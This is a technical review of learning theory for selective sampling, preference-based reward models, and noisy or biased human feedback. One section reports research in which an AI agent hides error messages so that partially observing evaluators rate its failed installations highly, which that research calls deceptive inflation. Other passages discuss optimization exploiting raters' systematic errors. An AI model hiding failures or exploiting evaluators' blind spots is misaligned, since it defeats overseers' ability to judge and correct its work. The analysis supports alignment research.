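The regret R is the total excess 0-1 loss over T questions, whether or not the learner asked about them. Let T_ε be the number of questions with |m(x)| ≤ ε, and let Q be the number of answers the learner buys. For every ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ ε·T_ε + O( (d·ln T + ln(T/δ))/ε ) and Q ≤ T_ε + O( d²·ln²(T/δ)/ε² ).

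If every gap exceeds h, then T_h = 0 and setting ε = h removes the first term of each bound. The regret is then of order d·ln(T)/h, so the average excess loss falls like 1/T up to a logarithmic factor, as it would if the learner requested an answer to every question, but the number of answers requested grows only like ln²T. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the questions in response to the learner's earlier behaviour.

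The constants are large. For d = 10, h = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and a million questions, the explicit bounds in the proof give a regret of at most about 7,200, or 0.7% of the number of questions. The bound on the number of human answers is 3.3 million, which is more than the number of questions. This bound is useful only for very long sequences. For 100 million questions, it is about 4.6 million.

If close questions are common, the learner keeps requesting answers to them. When 10% of questions are exact ties, T_ε is at least T/10, so the bound on the number of answers grows in proportion to T. Under the graded margin condition with exponent a, the excess loss falls like Q^(−(1+a)/2) in the number of answers requested, ignoring logarithms, compared with n^(−(1+a)/(2+a)) for a learner that requests every answer. If we also ignore constants, reaching an excess loss of 0.001 with a = 1 takes about 1,000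 answers instead of 32,000. For a = 0, the two rates are the same. Dekel and colleagues cite a result by Rui Castro and Robert Nowak that the selective rate cannot be improved in general.

The earlier paper *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling* (Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, 2010) found a benefit only for *a* above about 0.73. In its experiments on 20,000 Reuters news stories, selective learners used only a fraction of the labels and classified topics as well as learners that saw every label.

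All of this depends on the model being well specified. In the three-type example, a selective learner could become confident in the wrong answer to the third type and stop asking. The answers it collects also over-represent close questions, so they should not be used to estimate typical gaps or error rates without correction.

### Noisy experts and other models

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, extend the method to K possible answers and to any class F that contains the true model. Their learner asks if some model that fits the earlier answers well enough could still change its prediction. With T_ε defined by the gap between the two most common answers, and ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the loss, a finite class has

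R ≤ ε·T_ε + ln|F|/ε and Q ≤ T_ε + E·ln|F|/ε².

E is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of questions in which, for each question, some model nearly agrees with the truth on all the earlier questions but differs from it on that one. E is of order d for linear models but can be almost as large as |F| for other finite classes. It affects the number of answers needed but not the regret. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. If questions are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a smaller quantity called the disagreement coefficient can replace E.

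The method also applies to imitation learning, where a learner such as a robot takes a series of actions and can ask an expert what to do at each step. The expert sometimes gives a wrong answer, more often when the gap is small. Learning from recorded demonstrations by such an expert may require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task, but a learner that can ask questions avoids this. In its bounds, T_ε counts only the small-gap situations that the expert would meet when acting without noise, so it leaves out any others that a beginner wanders into.

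More recent work changes what the learner may do with a hard question:

- *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) adds the option of abstaining and aims for regret that grows more slowly than T with only logarithmically many answers.
- *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) considers classification under a safety requirement, where the learner can order a test instead of predicting. The difficulty depends on how often even an ideal safe policy would need the test, rather than on Tsybakov's exponent.
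- *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets the learner buy an expert's answer and then correct it. An expert whose numerical estimates are always 0.2 too high is still useful once the learner has discovered the error. The regret bound includes the cost of learning these corrections as well as the cost of buying the wrong answers.

Practical gains have been smaller than the theory suggests. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) tested methods of choosing questions when few labels are available. These methods improved results by only 1–4% over random choice, while data augmentation and training on unlabelled examples improved them by up to 60%. Choosing questions still helped after the other two techniques were in place, so Werner and colleagues recommend it as a last step.

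## Reward models trained on pairwise preferences

Chatbot developers often collect human feedback as comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give each reply a number, its reward, which then guides the chatbot's training. In the earlier notation, a question x is a prompt with two replies, and η(x) is the share of people who prefer the first. The earlier results therefore apply to comparisons, but the rewards add structure by linking comparisons that share a reply.

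### From choices to rewards

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each reply has a true reward r* and that

η(x) = e^(r*(first)) / (e^(r*(first)) + e^(r*(second))) = σ(Δ), where Δ = r*(first) − r*(second).

Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means minimizing the average of −ln σ(reward of the chosen reply − reward of the rejected reply). This is logistic loss, with the difference between the two estimated rewards as the score. Adding the same number to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

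*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this use of the model with its original use, ranking competitors. A public chatbot arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, plenty to estimate one number per chatbot. In reward modelling, each reply usually appears in only one comparison. That makes it impossible to estimate a separate reward for every reply, so a neural network has to predict rewards from the text.

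Since Δ is the log-odds of the choice, the earlier formula for the log-odds translates a gap into a reward difference:

Δ = ln((1 + h)/(1 − h)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin condition with gap h holds exactly when the two rewards in every comparison differ by at least ln((1 + h)/(1 − h)), which is 1.10 at h = 0.5.

These differences add up. If A beats B by 1.10 and B beats C by 1.10, then A beats C by 2.20, and 90% of people prefer A to C. If at least 75% of people prefer the better reply in every pair among five replies (a gap of 0.5 between the two shares), the best and worst replies must differ by at least 4.39. At least 98.8% of people then prefer the best to the worst. For ten replies the figure is 99.995%. A margin condition on all pairs of many replies therefore makes some comparisons almost unanimous.

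### Clear choices and uncertain rewards

When people almost all choose the same one of two replies, the order of the replies is easy to learn but the size of the difference is hard to learn, as with single questions. The table shows this with the curvature constant A (from the section on squared and logistic loss), which here equals 2/(η(1 − η)).

| Split of choices | Gap h | Reward difference | A, if no difference is larger | Change in reward difference if the majority share is one point lower |
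|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 8.1 | 0.04 |
| 75–25 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 10.7 | 0.05 |
| 90–10 | 0.8 | 2.20 | 22.2 | 0.11 |
| 99–1 | 0.98 | 4.60 | 202 | 0.70 |
| 99.9–0.1 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 2,002 | 2.41 |

The same factor 1/(η(1 − η)) appears in the error bound that Sun and colleagues prove for neural reward models, and they conclude that people should compare replies with similar rewards. This advice serves a different purpose from the margin condition, though the two seem to conflict. Picking the best of several replies requires only the right order. Fine-tuning usually also requires accurate reward differences, because the standard method multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(reward/β), where β controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. With β = 1 and two replies that were equally likely, a reward difference of 1.10 makes the better one 75% likely.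 If the reward model overestimates the difference as 2.20, the better one becomes 90% likely. A larger β can correct an error that multiplies all rewards by the same factor, but not one that inflates some more than others.

The problem also affects online learning, where the chatbot generates new replies during training and people compare them. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential constants in earlier guarantees to the choice of opponent, the reply that a new reply is compared with. Suppose the best reply has a reward of 5 and the chatbot's current reply has a reward of 4. Against a weak opponent with a reward of 0, the two replies win 99.3% and 98.2% of comparisons, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. Against an opponent with a reward of 4, they win 73% and 50%. Telling the two replies apart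 with the same confidence takes about 23 times as many comparisons against the weak opponent.

Many earlier methods drew the opponent from the original chatbot, which falls further behind as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues periodically replace the opponent with the latest version of the chatbot. They also reward exploration according to how often a reply might win, not how high its reward might be. The number of comparisons their method needs grows polynomially with the range of rewards, whereas earlier researchers had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable.

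*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies the total regret over T comparisons, meaning the total reward lost by not always showing the best reply. Rewards range from −S to S, η is the probability that a person prefers the first reply, and κ is the largest value of 1/(η(1 − η)). κ is about e^(2S), or more than 22,000 for S = 5. Earlier methods for rewards that are linear in d features had regret of order κd√T. The new algorithm picks the pair that maximizes the sum of the two estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference. It ends up comparing replies that are all close to the best, where the curvature η(1 − η) is near its maximum of 1/4, so the √T term in its regret does not depend on κ.

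Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, reach a similar result by pairing the reply that looks best with another reply on which plausible reward models disagree. The number of rounds with large reward errors may still be exponential in the range of rewards, but it grows only logarithmically with T. In both papers, the exponential constant remains in a term that matters less as T grows, but that term can take a long time to become negligible. Ignoring all other factors, a constant of 22,000 exceeds √T until T reaches about 480 million.

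A gap in rewards can help more than this. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, when every wrong choice yields at least a fixed amount less reward than the best one, the total regret of a learner that always follows its best-fitting reward model stays bounded as T grows. The chance of a wrong choice then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

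### A margin condition on the best reply

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, apply a margin condition only to comparisons that involve the best reply. Let a* be the reply with the highest true reward for a prompt and a′ any other reply. The condition is

P( share of people who prefer a* to a′ − 1/2 ≤ t ) ≤ c·t^(α/(1−α)) for 0 < t < 1/2,

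where the probability is over prompts and α lies between 0 and 1. This is the graded margin condition with Tsybakov's exponent written as α/(1 − α), as in Yan's notes. Replies other than the best may tie with one another, so the condition does not force a long chain of reward differences.

In Luo and colleagues' example, the share of people who prefer the best reply is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, which gives α = 1/2 and c = 2. This is the earlier example with m(x) = x. They describe α = 1 as the noiseless case, which is accurate if c stays fixed. But a population with noise and a fixed gap h also satisfies the condition for every α below 1, with c = (2/h)^(α/(1−α)).

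The condition implies that close rewards are rare too. Since σ(t) − 1/2 is at most t/4, a reward difference of t or less means that the best reply's share is at most t/4 above one half. Hence

P( r*(a*) − r*(a′) ≤ t ) ≤ c·(t/4)^(α/(1−α)).

Luo and colleagues prove the same result for the Thurstone model, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve. They prefer to start from people's choices because researchers can estimate winning probabilities but cannot observe true rewards. However, estimating how many of these probabilities lie close to 1/2 takes several answers per comparison (see the section on checking the gap).

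Regret here means the average true reward lost by taking the reply that the learned model ranks highest. Let D be the model's squared reward error, added up over the possible replies and averaged over prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ c₁·D^(1/(3−2α)) with the condition, and regret ≤ c₂·D^(1/3) without it,

for any reward model, however developers trained it. The proof divides prompts according to whether the best reply leads by more than some amount u:

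- On prompts with a smaller lead, a mistake costs at most about u. The condition limits the share of such prompts to order u^(α/(1−α)), so their total cost is of order u^(1/(1−α)).
- On the other prompts, the model can choose wrongly only if its reward errors add up to more than u. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts where this happens is of order D/u².

Choosing u to make the two terms equal gives the exponent 1/(3 − 2α). Without the margin condition, the first term is of order u and the same calculation gives 1/3.

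These exponents can be improved. If the model ranks a′ above a*, the reward lost is at most the model's error on a* plus its error on a′. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, regret is at most √(2D), so the exponent is 1/2 even without a margin condition. Adding the condition to this argument, as in the conversion from excess loss to wrong answers, gives an exponent of 1/(2 − α).

| α | Exponent of Luo and colleagues | Sharper exponent | Regret at D = 0.01, ignoring constants | Same, sharper exponent |
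|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 5/7 | 5/6 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Limit as α → 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A clear preference for the best reply still improves the rate, but by less than the original exponents suggest.

For deep networks, Luo and colleagues bound D by a quantity of order N^(−k/(d+2k)), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of comparisons, d the number of inputs and k the smoothness of the true reward. With d = 10 and k = 2 this is N^(−1/7), so halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. One of the two constants in the bound's denominator is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood, which is about 1/150 for Bradley-Terry rewards that differ by up to 5. Clear preferences therefore improve the exponent but make this constant smaller, which loosens the bound.

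The other constant measures how well the comparisons connect the replies. Suppose people often compare the first reply with the second and the second with the third, but compare the third with the fourth only once. The model can then have a low loss and still badly misjudge the fourth reply. Comparing every pair equally often avoids this, and comparing every reply with one reference reply is nearly as good. If there are many replies, comparing them only in a chain is much worse.

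The simulations use synthetic data rather than human answers. Each prompt is a list of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward for each of its two replies is a fixed wavy function of those numbers. The learner, a network with 4 layers of width 64, trains on 16,384 comparisons. Luo and colleagues replace the preference probabilities in 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, then measure regret on unaltered test data. Regret rises and varies more between runs as the share of replaced probabilities grows. The pattern is the same for the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models and for two other reward functions.

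The 1/h² rule predicts this result. The redrawn probabilities average 1/2 whatever the rewards are, so redrawing a share ν of them multiplies every gap by 1 − ν. When 80% are redrawn, the gaps are a fifth of their original size and the learner needs about 25 times as many comparisons, but it still has only 16,384. The simulation confirms that clearer choices help at a given sample size, but it doesn't test the exponent 1/(3 − 2α).

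Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. Filtering would work well in the simulation if someone could identify the redrawn comparisons, because discarding 80% of the data loses a factor of 5 and restoring the gaps gains a factor of 25. Real comparisons are often close because the replies are about equally good, in which case there is less to gain.

### Mislabelled and uncertain comparisons

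Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study DPO and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model. These methods treat β times the log of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its original probability as the reply's reward. DPO applies logistic loss to the difference between two such rewards, IPO applies squared loss, and SLiC applies hinge loss.

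The paper models noise in two ways. In mislabelled data, each correct label flips with probability ε, so every comparison has a gap of 1 − 2ε. In uncertain data, people choose the better reply with probability σ(Δ/ω), where a larger ω means more uncertainty. The second model is more realistic because close comparisons have more errors than clear ones. For example, ω = 2 turns a 75–25 split into about 63–37 and a 99–1 split into about 91–9.

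The guarantee concerns a simplified task in which the two replies are always the same two single words, and the prompt determines which is correct. The language model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Prompts with the same correct reply cluster around a common direction, and a larger γ means tighter clusters. Training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. If the two directions are far enough apart and

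ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ)·√(ln N / N) ),

then with high probability the trained model ranks at most a share c·exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))) of new comparisons wrongly, for some constant c. With d = 512, the exponential factor is 0.47 for γ = 1/8, 0.06 for γ = 1/4 and practically zero for γ = 1.

Solving the condition for N shows that the number of comparisons required for loosely clustered prompts grows like 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithms. Since 1 − 2ε is the gap h, this is the 1/h² rule with an extra factor of 1/γ² for the model's representation. Im and Li extend the result to uncertain data by calculating an equivalent flip rate.

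The first tests of the theory used artificial data that follow its assumptions, with 200 to 2,000 training examples. As the flip rate rose toward one half, accuracy stayed high at first, then fell almost linearly to 50%. The fall began at larger flip rates when clusters were tighter or there were more training examples.

They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama models on two sets of statements from Anthropic, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and one about willingness to make acausal trades. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of positive and negative examples were 5.1 apart for the first set and 18.3 apart for the second. Accuracy withstood more noise on the second set, under all three losses and both kinds of noise. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the examples most and was the most robust to flipped labels, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B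 ranked last on both measures.

Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-robust method if it is small. The check takes little compute, but it measures the model's representation, not how people answer. A model can separate two kinds of prompt well even if people disagree about both. The experiments also add artificial noise to fairly clean labels, and human errors may follow patterns that neither noise model includes.

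### When people have different preferences

A single Bradley-Terry model assumes that all disagreement is random. Suppose instead that each person has their own rewards and we want to learn the average reward across people. The share of people who choose a reply is then the average of σ(Δ) over people, which generally differs from σ of the average Δ.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which most people slightly prefer one reply and a minority strongly prefers the other. If the first reply's reward minus the second's is 1 for 70% of people and −5 for the other 30%, the average difference is −0.8, which favours the second reply. But 51.4% of choices go to the first, so logistic loss gives the first reply the higher reward.

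The paper proves that, for rewards linear in normally distributed features, logistic loss learns a weighted average of people's reward vectors. A person's weight is the average of σ′(Δ) over comparisons, so decisive people get less weight. For these features, the weight falls in inverse proportion to the length of the person's reward vector, so as their preferences grow stronger, their total influence levels off instead of vanishing. The paper therefore overstates the effect when it describes the most decisive people as ignored in the limit.

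The Sign Estimator replaces logistic loss with 0-1 loss on the sign of the reward difference, so it learns which reply people prefer but not by how much. It assumes symmetry, meaning that people are equally likely to depart from the average reward in either direction. Choices then split evenly when the average difference is zero, and a larger average difference in favor of a reply always raises the share of people choosing it. The majority answer therefore agrees with the sign of the average difference, and minimizing 0-1 loss finds it. Symmetry fails in the 70–30 example, so the Sign Estimator would also pick the first reply there. It corrects how logistic loss combines comparisons, but it cannot recover strengths of preference that the majority answers do not reflect.

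With linear rewards, the Sign Estimator recovers the direction of the average reward vector with an angular error of order n^(−1/3), up to logarithms. For small angles, the excess 0-1 loss is proportional to the square of the angle, so it falls like n^(−2/3). This agrees with the graded margin condition with exponent 1, which fits this setting because some comparisons lie arbitrarily close to a tie. The direction is enough for fine-tuning, because adjusting β can compensate for the vector's unknown length.

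Since 0-1 loss is hard to minimize exactly, Aouad and colleagues train their Sign Estimator on a smooth approximation that they make steeper during training. They tested it on 43,834 pairs of replies and 200 "digital twins", each a language model prompted with one real person's survey answers. Compared with logistic loss, the Sign Estimator reduced the angular error from 63° to 41° and the rate of disagreement with the average preference from 12% to 8%. It also did better than a method that sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each.

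The symmetry assumption did not hold in these tests, so the method does not seem to depend heavily on it. But the twins' preferences came from a language model, and the true rewards were linear fits to those preferences. The ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* also tests the method on real human-feedback datasets, where it predicted preferences more accurately than the standard approach.

### Adding a score margin to the loss

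Some developers train reward models with a shifted logistic loss like Mohri and Zhong's, which subtracts a margin ρ from the difference between the two replies' rewards. If people split 50–50 on a comparison, swapping the replies leaves the expected loss unchanged, so the reward difference that minimizes it is still 0 for every ρ. If they split 75–25, setting ρ = 1 raises the minimizing difference from 1.10 to 1.78, which would correspond to an 86–14 split under the Bradley-Terry model. The margin does not change how people answer, so the number of answers needed to identify the majority stays the same.

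Margins that vary between comparisons can add information if they come from additional judgments. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) use judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, and set the margin for the stronger one to the model's score difference on the weaker one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, whose scores come from language models, and derived the extra judgments from those scores. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, test accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. When they paired preferences at random, strong preferences appeared more often in that role and accuracy was lower, but the model wrote better replies and its score differences tracked the original scores more closely. Training a model to rank weak preferences correctly can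 thus make it worse at ranking strong ones, which matter more for the quality of the replies.

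## When most people give the wrong answer

So far we have assumed that the majority answer is correct. Suppose instead that 75% of people say the capital of Australia is Sydney. The gap on this question is still 0.5 and the earlier bounds still hold. The learner therefore finds the majority answer efficiently, but that answer is false.

### Two margin conditions

Let c(x) be the share of people who give the correct answer to question x minus the share who give the wrong one. It equals |m(x)| where the majority is right and −|m(x)| where the majority is wrong. There are then two margin conditions:

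- for the majority answer, |c(x)| ≥ h on every question;
- for the correct answer, c(x) ≥ h on every question.

The second condition is stronger because it also rules out systematic error. The earlier proofs use only the first condition. Human answers can provide evidence only for the first, because most people may agree on a wrong answer.

Let ε be the share of questions on which the majority answer is false. A learner that disagrees with the majority on a share w of questions has a true error rate between ε − w and ε + w. If the learner converges to the majority answer as it gets more data, w goes to zero and its true error rate approaches ε.

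Suppose the answers to every question split 75–25, the majority is wrong on 10% of questions, and the learner takes a majority vote on each question.

| Answers per question | Wrong where most people are right | Wrong where most people are wrong | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 10.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Collecting more answers per question helps the learner on most questions but hurts it on misconceptions, where most people give the wrong answer. Both effects are faster when the majority is larger. With 25 answers to a misconception, the true answer wins the vote 31% of the time if 55% of people give the wrong answer, but less than once in a billion votes if 95% do.

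Testing the model on more human answers does not expose the problem. In the example, a model that always gives the majority answer matches 75% of individual answers, while one that is always correct matches only 70%. A developer who picks the model with the higher test accuracy would discard the one that is always correct.

### Two worlds with identical answers

Without further information, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε/2 if the majority may be wrong on a share ε of the questions. To see why, compare two possible worlds in which people answer every question in exactly the same way. The majority is always right in the first world but wrong on a set of questions with share ε in the second. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any learner behaves the same way in both. Whatever it answers on those disputed questions is wrong in at least one world. Its error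 rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least ε, so one of them is at least ε/2.

If the misconceptions could be anywhere, the limit rises to ε. Suppose a learner departs from the majority on a share q of questions. Averaged over all possible sets of misconceptions of size ε, its error rate is

ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)q = ε + (1 − 2ε)q,

which is at least ε when ε is at most 1/2. Some set of misconceptions must be at least as bad as the average, so no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε. Always giving the majority answer achieves this limit.

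Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, apply the same idea to a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and receives scores from several evaluators. In one world, an honest minority reports the true rewards and a biased majority reports the reverse. In the other, each group gives the same reports as in the first, but the majority is honest. The learner's total loss must grow in proportion to the number of rounds in one of these worlds, even if it uses a robust average such as the median. The printed proof changes only the honest evaluators' reports, so the scores differ between its two worlds. Exchanging the roles of the two groups, as above, repairs the argument.

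The same ambiguity appears in other models of human feedback. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a trust weight that can be negative, so the learner can reverse a consistently wrong expert's answers and learn from them. But changing the sign of both the reward and every weight leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and the method relies on most experts being reliable to select the right version. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar problem, where a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

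### Is label noise a good model of human error?

Neural networks can tolerate many wrong labels when the correct label is still the most common, which may not be the case when the labels come from people. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, and a network trained on these images still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. With ten possible digits and 100 random copies, the correct label appears on average 11 times in 101 and each wrong label 10 times, a gap of about 0.01.

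Their results roughly follow the 1/h² rule. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 correct labels with 10 random labels per correct one, and 10,000 with 50. The total, including random labels, rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The gap fell from 1/11 to 1/51, so the rule predicts a factor of about 21.

Rolnick and colleagues also concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits. Performance stayed close to that under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one, and they did not test beyond that point. In all their experiments, the noise could depend on the correct digit but not on the individual image. The optimistic side of the dispute therefore relies on the margin condition holding for the correct answer.

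Pessimists deny that this condition holds. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The model that best predicts their answers therefore predicts the errors too. This argument requires that the majority be wrong on some questions and that the model be able to learn which ones.

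Regular errors do not make the learned answer wrong if they are a minority of the answers. If people label a fifth of all handwritten 1s as 7s, a network trained on logistic loss learns to give 7 a probability of 20% for images of 1s, but its most likely answer is still 1. These errors can still distort rewards, because rewards depend on the probabilities as well as on which answer is more common.

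The earlier formula for excess 0-1 loss, with c in place of |m|, shows when errors in the majority do harm. If a class contains the truthful model, then for any other model f

excess loss of f over the truthful model = E[ c(X) · 1{f is wrong} ].

The truthful model has the lowest loss in the class if, for every other model f, the average of c over the questions f gets wrong is positive. In the example with 10% misconceptions, suppose misconceptions make up 10% of the questions each other model gets wrong. The average of c is then 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the truthful model has the lowest loss, and the excess-loss condition holds with B = 2.5 instead of 2. Now suppose instead that the misconceptions are all the questions about capital cities, and some model gets exactly those wrong. The average of c over those questions is −0.5, so that model has a lower loss than the truthful one.

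So a learner can do better than ε when the errors are scattered and its class is too restricted to reproduce them. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because restricting the class means assuming that the truth follows a pattern simple enough to rule out the second world.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, find a similar effect in language models that train on maths problems using majority votes among their own answers. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of how a training step changes the output on that problem. In the first batch for one model, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet the step still raised the expected share of correct answers on 82% of them. For large batches, wrong labels push the step off course by an amount, relative to the correct step, of

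ε·(s_e/s_g)·√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and the correct update on a single problem, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well the errors and the correct updates each align across problems. If the errors are unrelated to one another, ρ_e is zero and the errors cancel. If the errors match the correct updates in size and alignment, the formula gives ε.

Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels did not change the direction of the step. The step lost that direction when the same share was flipped by a shared rule based on length, which marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail on widely held misconceptions. Even in their experiments, training on correct labels ended with a more accurate model.

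The size of the errors matters as well as their frequency. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's claim, distinguishes ratings that are slightly off everywhere from ratings that are far off in some regions, and treats the second kind as the dangerous one. In one example, queues take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it. One participant suggests that a trillion varied examples might constrain every dimension that people care about. More examples would help in regions that the ratings don't yet cover, but by the two-worlds argument they would not help where the ratings are wrong.

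### Bias on a small share of questions

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is biased on only a share ε of contexts. The true rewards on those contexts differ between two worlds. Let γ be the reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong world, and h the gap in people's answers there. In this report's notation, the bound states that after n answers any learner loses at least

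(γ/4)·exp( −n·ε·h·ln((1 + h)/(1 − h)) )

in one of the worlds. With ε = 1% and h = 0.2, that is 11% of γ after 1,000 answers but less than 0.01% after 10,000. So the bound describes a delay, whereas the two-worlds argument gives a permanent loss.

The difference comes from a step in Gaikwad's proof that treats people's answers as different in the two worlds, although they are the same under the paper's definitions. In one world, action A is better and 60% of people choose it. In the other, B is better but only 40% choose it, so 60% still choose A. Collecting more answers therefore cannot show which world we are in. The bound is true but far too weak, because if the stakes are the same in both worlds, the worst-case loss stays at least γ/2.

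This also affects Gaikwad's remedy, an oracle that flags the biased contexts. In the paper, the learner collects answers only on flagged contexts and follows the majority. In the example above, reducing the loss to γ/10 would take about 115 answers, found by searching through about 11,500 contexts. But if the answers are the same in both worlds, the learner must know both where the bias might be and whether the majority is wrong there, so that it can reverse the answers if so.

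Adding raters does not remove the loss either. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* that if each rater's choice probabilities deviate from an ideal judge's by at most ω in total over K comparisons, the best achievable regret with M raters is of order √(K/M) + ω, up to logarithmic factors. If the probabilities are off by 0.5 on 1% of 10,000 comparisons, then ω = 50. Going from 1 rater to 100 lowers the first term from 100 to 10, but the second stays at 50. Treating the answers as unbiased can be much worse, with regret of order ω√K in some cases, capped at order K.

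A small ε can also grow when a system optimizes against the ratings. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies contain a flaw that raters mistake for a merit, and these replies get the highest rewards. The highest-rewarded of 100 random replies then has the flaw 63% of the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of the same effect in AI-generated safety research, where optimization would shift mistakes toward the kinds that reviewers are least likely to catch.

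### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses one cause of systematic error. The human evaluator sees only some of the results of an AI agent's actions, forms a belief about the rest, and judges accordingly. Standard training assumes that the evaluator sees everything, so it learns how good each outcome looks on average under the evaluator's beliefs, instead of how good the outcome is.

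In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a reported failure 0 and a hidden failure −0.1, because it takes longer to repair. A user who sees no error message thinks the installation probably worked and values the outcome at 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 71% of such users prefer the hidden failure to the reported one. The wrong answer leads by a gap of 0.42, and asking more users who see the same screen only strengthens the evidence for it.

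The main theorem follows from a simple identity. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

If the policy with the highest apparent value and the policy with the highest true value are each best by only one measure, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, as when the agent hides errors. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification when the agent sacrifices true value to make a good impression, for example by filling the screen with needlessly detailed logs. The theorem assumes that what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of what happened.

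If designers know the evaluator's beliefs, they can build them into the reward model. Sometimes the evaluator's choices then determine the true value of every outcome, up to a constant. In other cases, several sets of values fit the same choices. Suppose two outcomes look identical to the evaluator, who thinks they are equally likely. Raising the value of one by 1 and lowering the value of the other by 1 leaves every choice unchanged, so designers can't tell from the choices alone which outcome is better.

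### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

Developers increasingly replace human labels with cheaper ones from AI judges, which have their own biases, such as a preference for longer replies. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) correct these biases with a small human-labelled sample. They calculate the training loss on many AI labels, use the human sample to estimate how much the AI's errors change that loss, and subtract that estimate.

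The same method can estimate how often people prefer one kind of reply. If the AI disagrees with people on 5% of comparisons, 500 human labels are enough to estimate its bias with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. With human labels alone, the same precision could take up to 2,500 labels. The saving shrinks as the AI disagrees with people more often.

Xia and colleagues also reweight the human sample when its replies come from a different source than the AI-labelled ones. This works only if the human sample covers every kind of reply that matters. In all their experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the corrected methods performed nearly as well as training on clean labels. But the correction treats human labels as the truth, so it can remove only the errors that the AI adds and does not change ε.

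*CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean labels to estimate how noisy the feedback is on each question. Let μ be the chance of recording 0 when the true preference is 1, and ν the chance of recording 1 when it is 0. The probability that the true preference is 1 is then

(share recorded as 1 − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

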